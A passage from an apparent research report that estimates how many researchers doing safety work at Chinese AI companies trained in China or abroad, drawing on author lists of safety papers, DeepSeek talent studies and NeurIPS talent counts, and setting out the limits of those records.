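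Tsinghua has closer documented ties to Zhipu, and they show why internships and jobs need separate columns. According to the OpenReview profile *Ji Qi*, Qi took a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua from 2020 to 2025 and interned at Zhipu in 2024 and 2025. Qi then became a postdoctoral researcher at Tsinghua. Counting only company affiliations would turn this into a move from Tsinghua to Zhipu. Qi works on language processing and on models that handle both text and images, and was not an author of the ChatGLM-RLHF paper, so this is not a case of safety skills moving either.

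| Tie to a company | Documented example | Evidence about safety skills |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Seven Peking University authors of Baichuan 2 | They had the skills; their tasks are unknown |
| Internship | Ji Qi at Zhipu | None |
| Job | Du Zhengxiao, a core research employee at Zhipu | He co-wrote ChatGLM-RLHF |
| Award or scholarship | Ji, from Apple and a Tencent-backed programme | None |

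Du is the best example of someone with a Tsinghua affiliation who worked on RLHF and then stayed in a company post, at Zhipu. But Zhipu came out of Tsinghua, so his career shows little about whether an unrelated company could recruit people with the same skills.

Moves from Tsinghua to companies that its professors did not found, or from Shanghai AI Laboratory to any developer, would be much stronger evidence. No such move is documented among the safety researchers, but this again mainly reflects limited searching. SafetyBench and ShieldLM came from Tsinghua, and SALAD-Bench and SafeWork-R1 came from Shanghai; their authors are the people most worth following. Staff who hold posts at both Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime are a separate case because they have not left one employer for the other.

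### The degrees of company safety authors

Qwen3Guard and ChatGLM-RLHF are useful starting points for tracing company researchers back to where they trained, because both cover safety-related work and list the people who did it, but those people's degrees are mostly unknown.

| Doctorate | Qwen3Guard (43 authors) | ChatGLM-RLHF (11 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 0 found | 2 |
| Abroad | 0 found | 2 |
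| Hong Kong | 0 found | 0 found |
| Not checked | 43 | 7 |

ChatGLM-RLHF lists 11 authors. The four whose doctorates are known are the professors listed under Tsinghua alone. The other seven, whose degrees have not been checked, all have a Zhipu affiliation, and their training matters most for this question. Depending on where they earned their degrees, the mainland-trained share of all 11 could be between 18% and 82%.

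Five of the seven also gave a Tsinghua affiliation, and they may well have been doctoral students there, which would make a high mainland share likely. But an affiliation doesn't show where someone earned their degrees, and a Tsinghua student may have taken a bachelor's or master's degree abroad. Students who had not finished their doctorates when they wrote the paper would also need a separate category.

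The Alibaba list is harder to use because the Qwen team gives no affiliation except its own name and does not mark interns, so readers can't tell a visiting student from a manager. The team does separate ten core contributors from 33 others, whom it lists alphabetically. Starting with the ten makes sense because someone among the 33 may have contributed translations when the team put its training data into 15 more languages, and that person's education would reveal little about who taught Alibaba to do safety work.

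Even a complete count would need to be compared with the company's technical staff as a whole. If 80% of Alibaba's technical staff were home-trained (an invented figure), a random group of 43 would include about 34 home-trained people, and usually between 29 and 39. Finding 36 among the Qwen3Guard authors would therefore not be evidence that alignment laboratories had supplied them.

Looking for graduates of those laboratories is a stronger test because they are rare. If the Peking, Tsinghua, Shanghai and Fudan groups had trained 1% of Alibaba's technical staff, a random list of 43 staff would include three or more of their graduates only about once in a hundred times. Three such names on the Qwen3Guard list would therefore be good evidence that Alibaba looked for people with this training. Qwen3Guard lists none of the Peking group's authors, as would be expected by chance if Alibaba did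 not look for them, but this check covers only one of the four groups and only some of its members.

### Home-trained students and returnee supervisors

The opposition between home-trained researchers and returnees assumes that each person's training was either Chinese or foreign. The supervisors' careers cast doubt on that.

| Senior researcher | Group | Training and posts abroad | Likely category |
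|---|---|---|---|
| Yaodong Yang | Peking University | Master's, doctorate and several posts in Britain | Returnee |
| Dong Yuxiao | Tsinghua | Doctorate and work in the United States | Returnee |
| Wang Hongning | Tsinghua | Doctorate and work in the United States | Returnee |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Years at IBM | Probably returnee |
| Huang Minlie | Tsinghua | None found; doctorate from Tsinghua | Probably home-trained |
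| Tang Jie | Tsinghua | None found; doctorate from Tsinghua | Probably home-trained |

Yang earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, then a master's and a doctorate at Imperial College London and University College London. According to the Berggruen Institute, he was later an assistant professor at King's College London, a principal researcher at Huawei's British operation and a senior manager at the insurer AIG. This report classifies research posts by location, not by the employer's nationality, so a Huawei post in Britain counts as foreign and a post at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as Chinese.

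Whether Zhou counts as a returnee depends on where he worked for IBM. The company also ran a research laboratory in Beijing, so his time there would count only if he spent it outside the mainland. Knowing where he earned his doctorate would help to settle this, but that has not been checked. Huang and Tang would also be returnees if they held posts abroad after their doctorates.

Ji fits the pattern of a home-trained student with a returnee supervisor, and they are the only pair whose careers are both documented. Pan worked with Yang on all three papers, but Pan's public profile does not name his supervisor. At Tsinghua, two of the professors on ChatGLM-RLHF trained abroad and two trained in China, and the paper does not show who supervised the younger authors. The pattern exists at Peking University, is plausible for part of Tsinghua, and is unknown in Shanghai, where a director may have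 little influence on how junior staff learn.

Yang's main fields include reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems. He was publishing with Ji and Dai by 2022, the year OpenAI published InstructGPT, so he is unlikely to have learned to fine-tune chat models for safety in London. He more probably brought back expertise in reinforcement learning, which the team then combined with constrained-learning work that Ji and Dai had begun with Zhejiang's Gang Pan.

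Judging by Ji's record, the group changed subject quickly. In 2022 he and Yang were on a team that won a NeurIPS contest to control a simulated human hand, and about a year later both co-authored the Baichuan 2 paper. Their experience of training agents by trial and error was relevant to RLHF but had little to do with what a chatbot should refuse. They must have learned about refusals during 2023, largely from published work and from the labelling project for BeaverTails.

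This makes it hard to assign the Peking group's contribution to either side. A headcount would add Ji, Pan and probably Dai to the domestic laboratories' total, while a count of supervisors would favour Britain. Neither count would show that all of them learned safety fine-tuning in Beijing at roughly the same time, from methods that OpenAI and Anthropic had described. A defender of the returnee explanation could reply that students needed Yang's foreign training to use those methods. Ji and Dai published constrained-learning papers without him, which is evidence against the strongest version of that reply, though Gang Pan's own training could still support it.

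### Missing people and misleading names

Career records on the web are more complete for people who want to be found. An academic needs a homepage to attract students, grants and invitations, but an engineer who joins ByteDance has less reason to keep one up to date. The four Peking authors whose later posts are known were all at universities or research institutes, which is what this bias would produce even if many of their colleagues had gone into industry. Someone who left for a company and stopped publishing could also disappear from the record.

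Successful projects are also easier to trace, because published papers name the people who worked on them, as BeaverTails and Baichuan 2 do. A student who spent a year on a failed safety project and then joined a company may know just as much about safety training, but there is no paper from which to trace that student's move.

Matching people by name can count one person as two or several people as one. Dai has two first names in English, so he can look like two people. Many different people share a name when it is written without Chinese characters, and the Qwen3Guard list includes a Yang Liu, a Yi Zhang and a Xinyu Zhang, all common names. The dblp publication list for Jiaming Ji contains papers on traffic in data centres and on detecting flexible objects, which look like the work of namesakes. The list also gives Boyuan Chen's name as Boyuan Zhang on the first version of BeaverTails.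 Anyone using a computer to match names for a count would need to check each match by hand.

Author lists also leave out people who may have carried skills between universities and companies. According to Ji and colleagues, the BeaverTails labelling team had its own quality control department, which rechecked the workers' judgements and stayed in regular contact with the researchers. The department's staff, who can't be identified from the author list, had to learn how to turn a vague idea of harm into rules that more than 70 people could apply. If they later managed labelling for a company's chat model, they brought some of the project's most practical safety knowledge.

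## Counts of home-trained and returnee researchers

Public career histories cover only a handful of the people who worked on safety at Chinese companies. Much larger counts exist for Chinese AI researchers in general and for the staff of one company, DeepSeek. These counts give background for judging a safety team, but none shows who was on one.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) studied the 223 people listed on five DeepSeek papers, from the company's first language model in January 2024 to R1 a year later. The study was published by the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Zegart and Johnston searched for the 223 people in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records authors' institutions.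 They found 211 profiles, 201 of which included at least one institution, and used software to put each person's institutions in date order.

Of the 201 authors, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, 49 (24%) had an American affiliation at some point, and 41 had affiliations in other foreign countries but not in the United States. In 2025, 171 of the authors had a Chinese affiliation. Excluding the 111 with only Chinese affiliations leaves 60 (30% of all authors) who had previously had a foreign affiliation, which is the study's closest approximation to a count of returnees.

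Of the 49 researchers with experience in the United States, 31 had spent one year there, nine had spent two to four years, and nine had spent five or more.

Of the 49, 32 (65%) ended up in China. Nineteen started there, went abroad and came back. Eleven had an American institution first and a Chinese one last, and two moved between the countries several times before ending in China. Johnston and Zegart put the share at nearly 70% in a summary of the study. Many of the 11 may be ordinary returnees, because a student with a Chinese bachelor's degree who published a first paper in California would seem to have started in America.

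Zegart and Johnston treat these returns as a sign that the United States is failing to keep the researchers it trains, but their sample was people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, most of whom were bound to be in China. For *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) instead took 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions in 2019 and looked them up six years later. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

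The ten who left for China were unusually influential. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and set up Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He counts the same as a newly hired engineer in a headcount.

### Errors in the records

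Some of the DeepSeek authors' foreign ties are almost certainly mistakes. The study's list of American institutions includes ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Both names often appear in the small print of published papers, so software probably mistook them for employers. The list also includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas, so OpenAlex may have merged some DeepSeek staff with medical researchers of the same name.

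False foreign ties make the home-trained share look too low. Missing ties have the opposite effect, since a catalogue of publications does not show, for example, that someone took a master's degree in London if they published nothing there.

The Economist reported in 2026 that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston count 18 core contributors and link at least four of them to foreign institutions: Daya Guo, Qihao Zhu, Zhihong Shao and Dejian Yang. Zhu, for example, has an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon, and Shao has one with the University of Michigan. Both accounts could be right if these were student visits or internships. The home-trained share of the 18 is therefore 100% if only a foreign degree counts as training abroad, and at most 78% if any time abroad counts.

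Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". This description fits the core contributors, but the evidence that it fits the full author list is weaker.

### What counts as foreign training

The same 201 careers give very different answers depending on how much time abroad makes someone foreign-trained.

| Test for foreign experience | Authors who meet it | Authors who do not |
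|---|---|---|
| Any institution outside China | 90 (45%) | 111 (55%) |
| Any American institution | 49 (24%) | 152 (76%) |
| Two years or more in the United States | 18 (9%) | 183 (91%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 (4%) | 192 (96%) |

An American doctorate takes about five years, so the last row is a rough stand-in for American doctorates. The study does not report how long the 41 people with ties only to other countries stayed there. If home-trained is defined by where people earned their doctorates, about 75% of the authors would be home-trained if all 41 earned theirs abroad, and about 96% if none did.

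Many of the one-year stays abroad look like student visits. If such visits do not count as leaving China but foreign degrees and research posts do, the home-trained share at DeepSeek is probably above 55%.

### The 2026 update

Hoover Institution (2026) repeated the count in June 2026, adding DeepSeek's papers on its V3.2 and V4 models.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
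| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The main result barely changed, but the number of authors without a known affiliation rose from 22 to 85. The home-trained share would be 65% if all 85 had studied and worked only in China, and 41% if none had. The true share is probably in the upper part of that range. In the 2025 study, authors whose profiles named no institution had published very little, which suggests they were junior and so had had less time to go abroad.

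The update also shows that the records are unstable. In 2025, 31 people had worked on all five papers, and Zegart and Johnston called them the Key Team. In 2026, 31 people had worked on all seven. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these are almost certainly the same people. But the first study found that 14 of the 28 with known careers had never left China, and the second found that ten of the 31 had never left. At least four people therefore gained a foreign institution on their record in little more than a year, while working on DeepSeek's models. It is more likely that the catalogue changed than that four people took foreign posts.

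DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 148 people in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two with mixed roles. It has no label for safety. Annotators and compliance staff may have had as much influence as the engineers on what DeepSeek's models refuse, but they are less likely to have publications that can be traced in a catalogue.

In the study, 20 authors had been at Peking University and 16 at Tsinghua. Both universities are large, so an affiliation with either does not show that an author belonged to its alignment group.

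### Authors at a leading conference

For the field as a whole, most counts use researchers whose papers were accepted at the NeurIPS conference. The think tank MacroPolo started the series with a random sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference, and defined a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), 34% of the researchers from China worked there and 56% worked in the United States. Of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in America, 88% stayed to work and 10% went back.

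MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* covered the 2022 conference. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued the series in September 2026, covering more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The Economist had already applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from that conference, with almost 4,000 authors, according to La Nación's Spanish version of the article, *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

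| Conference | Authors with a first degree from China | Share of those working in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (MacroPolo) | 29% | 34% |
| 2022 (MacroPolo; Carnegie Endowment) | 47% | 57% |
| 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | 57% | 69% |
| 2025 (The Economist) | 50% | 68% |

The two 2025 counts give different figures for how many authors came from China, but nearly the same figure for how many of those authors work there. Over six years, the typical workplace of Chinese authors shifted from the United States to China.

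Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* calculates from Carnegie's data that 97% of the roughly 4,100 authors working in China "were trained there". The data do not give the share of returnees, because they count people as trained where they earned their first degree. Yang Zhilin, for example, would be among the 97% despite his American doctorate.

The Economist's figures allow a rough estimate of the home-trained share, based on where researchers went to graduate school. Of every 100 authors who took first degrees in China, about 60 continued their studies there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which reports the same analysis. At most 40 therefore went abroad for graduate school. Of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, 28% had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019, so at most 11 of the 40 came back. About 68 of the 100 worked in China, so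 at most 16% of those 68 were returnees and at least 84% were home-trained.

Counting research jobs abroad would lower that figure, but the conference studies do not record them. MacroPolo's staff collected each researcher's first degree, highest degree and current employer, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. A Tsinghua graduate who spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher in Toronto and then returned would appear in that data as if he had never left. MacroPolo also counts Hong Kong as part of China, while the DeepSeek study lists it separately.

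Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a public database, sorts researchers by where they earned their doctorates. Its data come from 10,969 profiles on OpenReview, a website many AI conferences use to review papers. Of those with Chinese doctorates, 79% are now in China. The Atlas finds that people who return from abroad tend to do so after seven to ten years. If that holds for safety specialists, someone who finished an American doctorate in 2022, the year of InstructGPT, would typically return between 2029 and 2032. Many people who could bring back experience of American safety training may therefore still be abroad.

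The conference samples also differ from company staff. They over-represent universities, according to Hindustan Times. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at leading conferences to win promotion, and that the best American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little. The counts also omit people who never submit papers, such as a ByteDance engineer who only labels harmful prompts.

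### From a company's staff to its safety team

Even a perfect count of a company's home-trained and returnee researchers would be weak evidence of where the few who work on safety trained. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, of whom 120 (60%) are home-trained and 80 are returnees, and ten of the 200 do safety fine-tuning. Those ten could all be home-trained, all be returnees, or be any mix of the two.

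If the company had picked the ten at random, the most likely result would be six home-trained people and four returnees. Returnees would still outnumber home-trained people about 16% of the time, and the split would be even about 20% of the time. Companies do not pick at random, however. A returnee who leads the team may recruit former colleagues from abroad, and a professor who consults for the company may send it her students.

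The makeup of the safety team also barely affects the company's total. The home-trained share of the other 190 researchers would be 63% if all ten safety researchers were returnees and 58% if all ten were home-trained. This five-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the DeepSeek records, so nobody could infer the makeup of a company's safety team from its published share.

The same difficulty applies to DeepSeek. Its 55% is a reasonable but weak guess for its safety staff if nothing else is known about them. It is an even weaker guess for Alibaba or ByteDance, which recruit differently and have far larger workforces.

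### The missing count

None of these studies counts safety researchers in Chinese companies by where they trained. The DeepSeek study covers one company and has no safety category. The conference studies cover technical AI research in general, and Concordia AI's work on Chinese safety research counts papers and groups. Companies hold the necessary personnel records, so someone may have made such a count without publishing it.

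A useful count would require companies to name the people who wrote the safety rules, collected the harmful prompts, trained the reward models and tested the results for a particular model. DeepSeek's papers already list contributors by role, so adding a safety label would take little effort. Without such labels, a researcher would have to rely on interviews or on safety papers, which have short author lists and have so far provided few known degrees.

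For each person, the count would need:

- the place and date of every degree and research post, with Hong Kong recorded separately;
- the length of any visit abroad, and whether the person went as a student or an employee;
- any time in the Peking, Tsinghua, Shanghai or Fudan alignment groups;
- the supervisor's own training;
- the date of joining the company, because someone who arrived after a method was in use could not have brought it.

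Researchers would have to check these details by hand and collect the same details for a comparison group of technical staff the company hired in the same years for other work.

Small groups also make the comparison imprecise. If 60% of the comparison group were home-trained, a safety group of 50 picked at random from it would usually be between about 46% and 74% home-trained. Narrowing that range to 50–70% would take about 90 people, which probably means combining several companies. Whoever does the count would then also have to report each company separately, because a combined figure for a team of Tsinghua graduates at Zhipu and a team of returnees at ByteDance would describe neither team.
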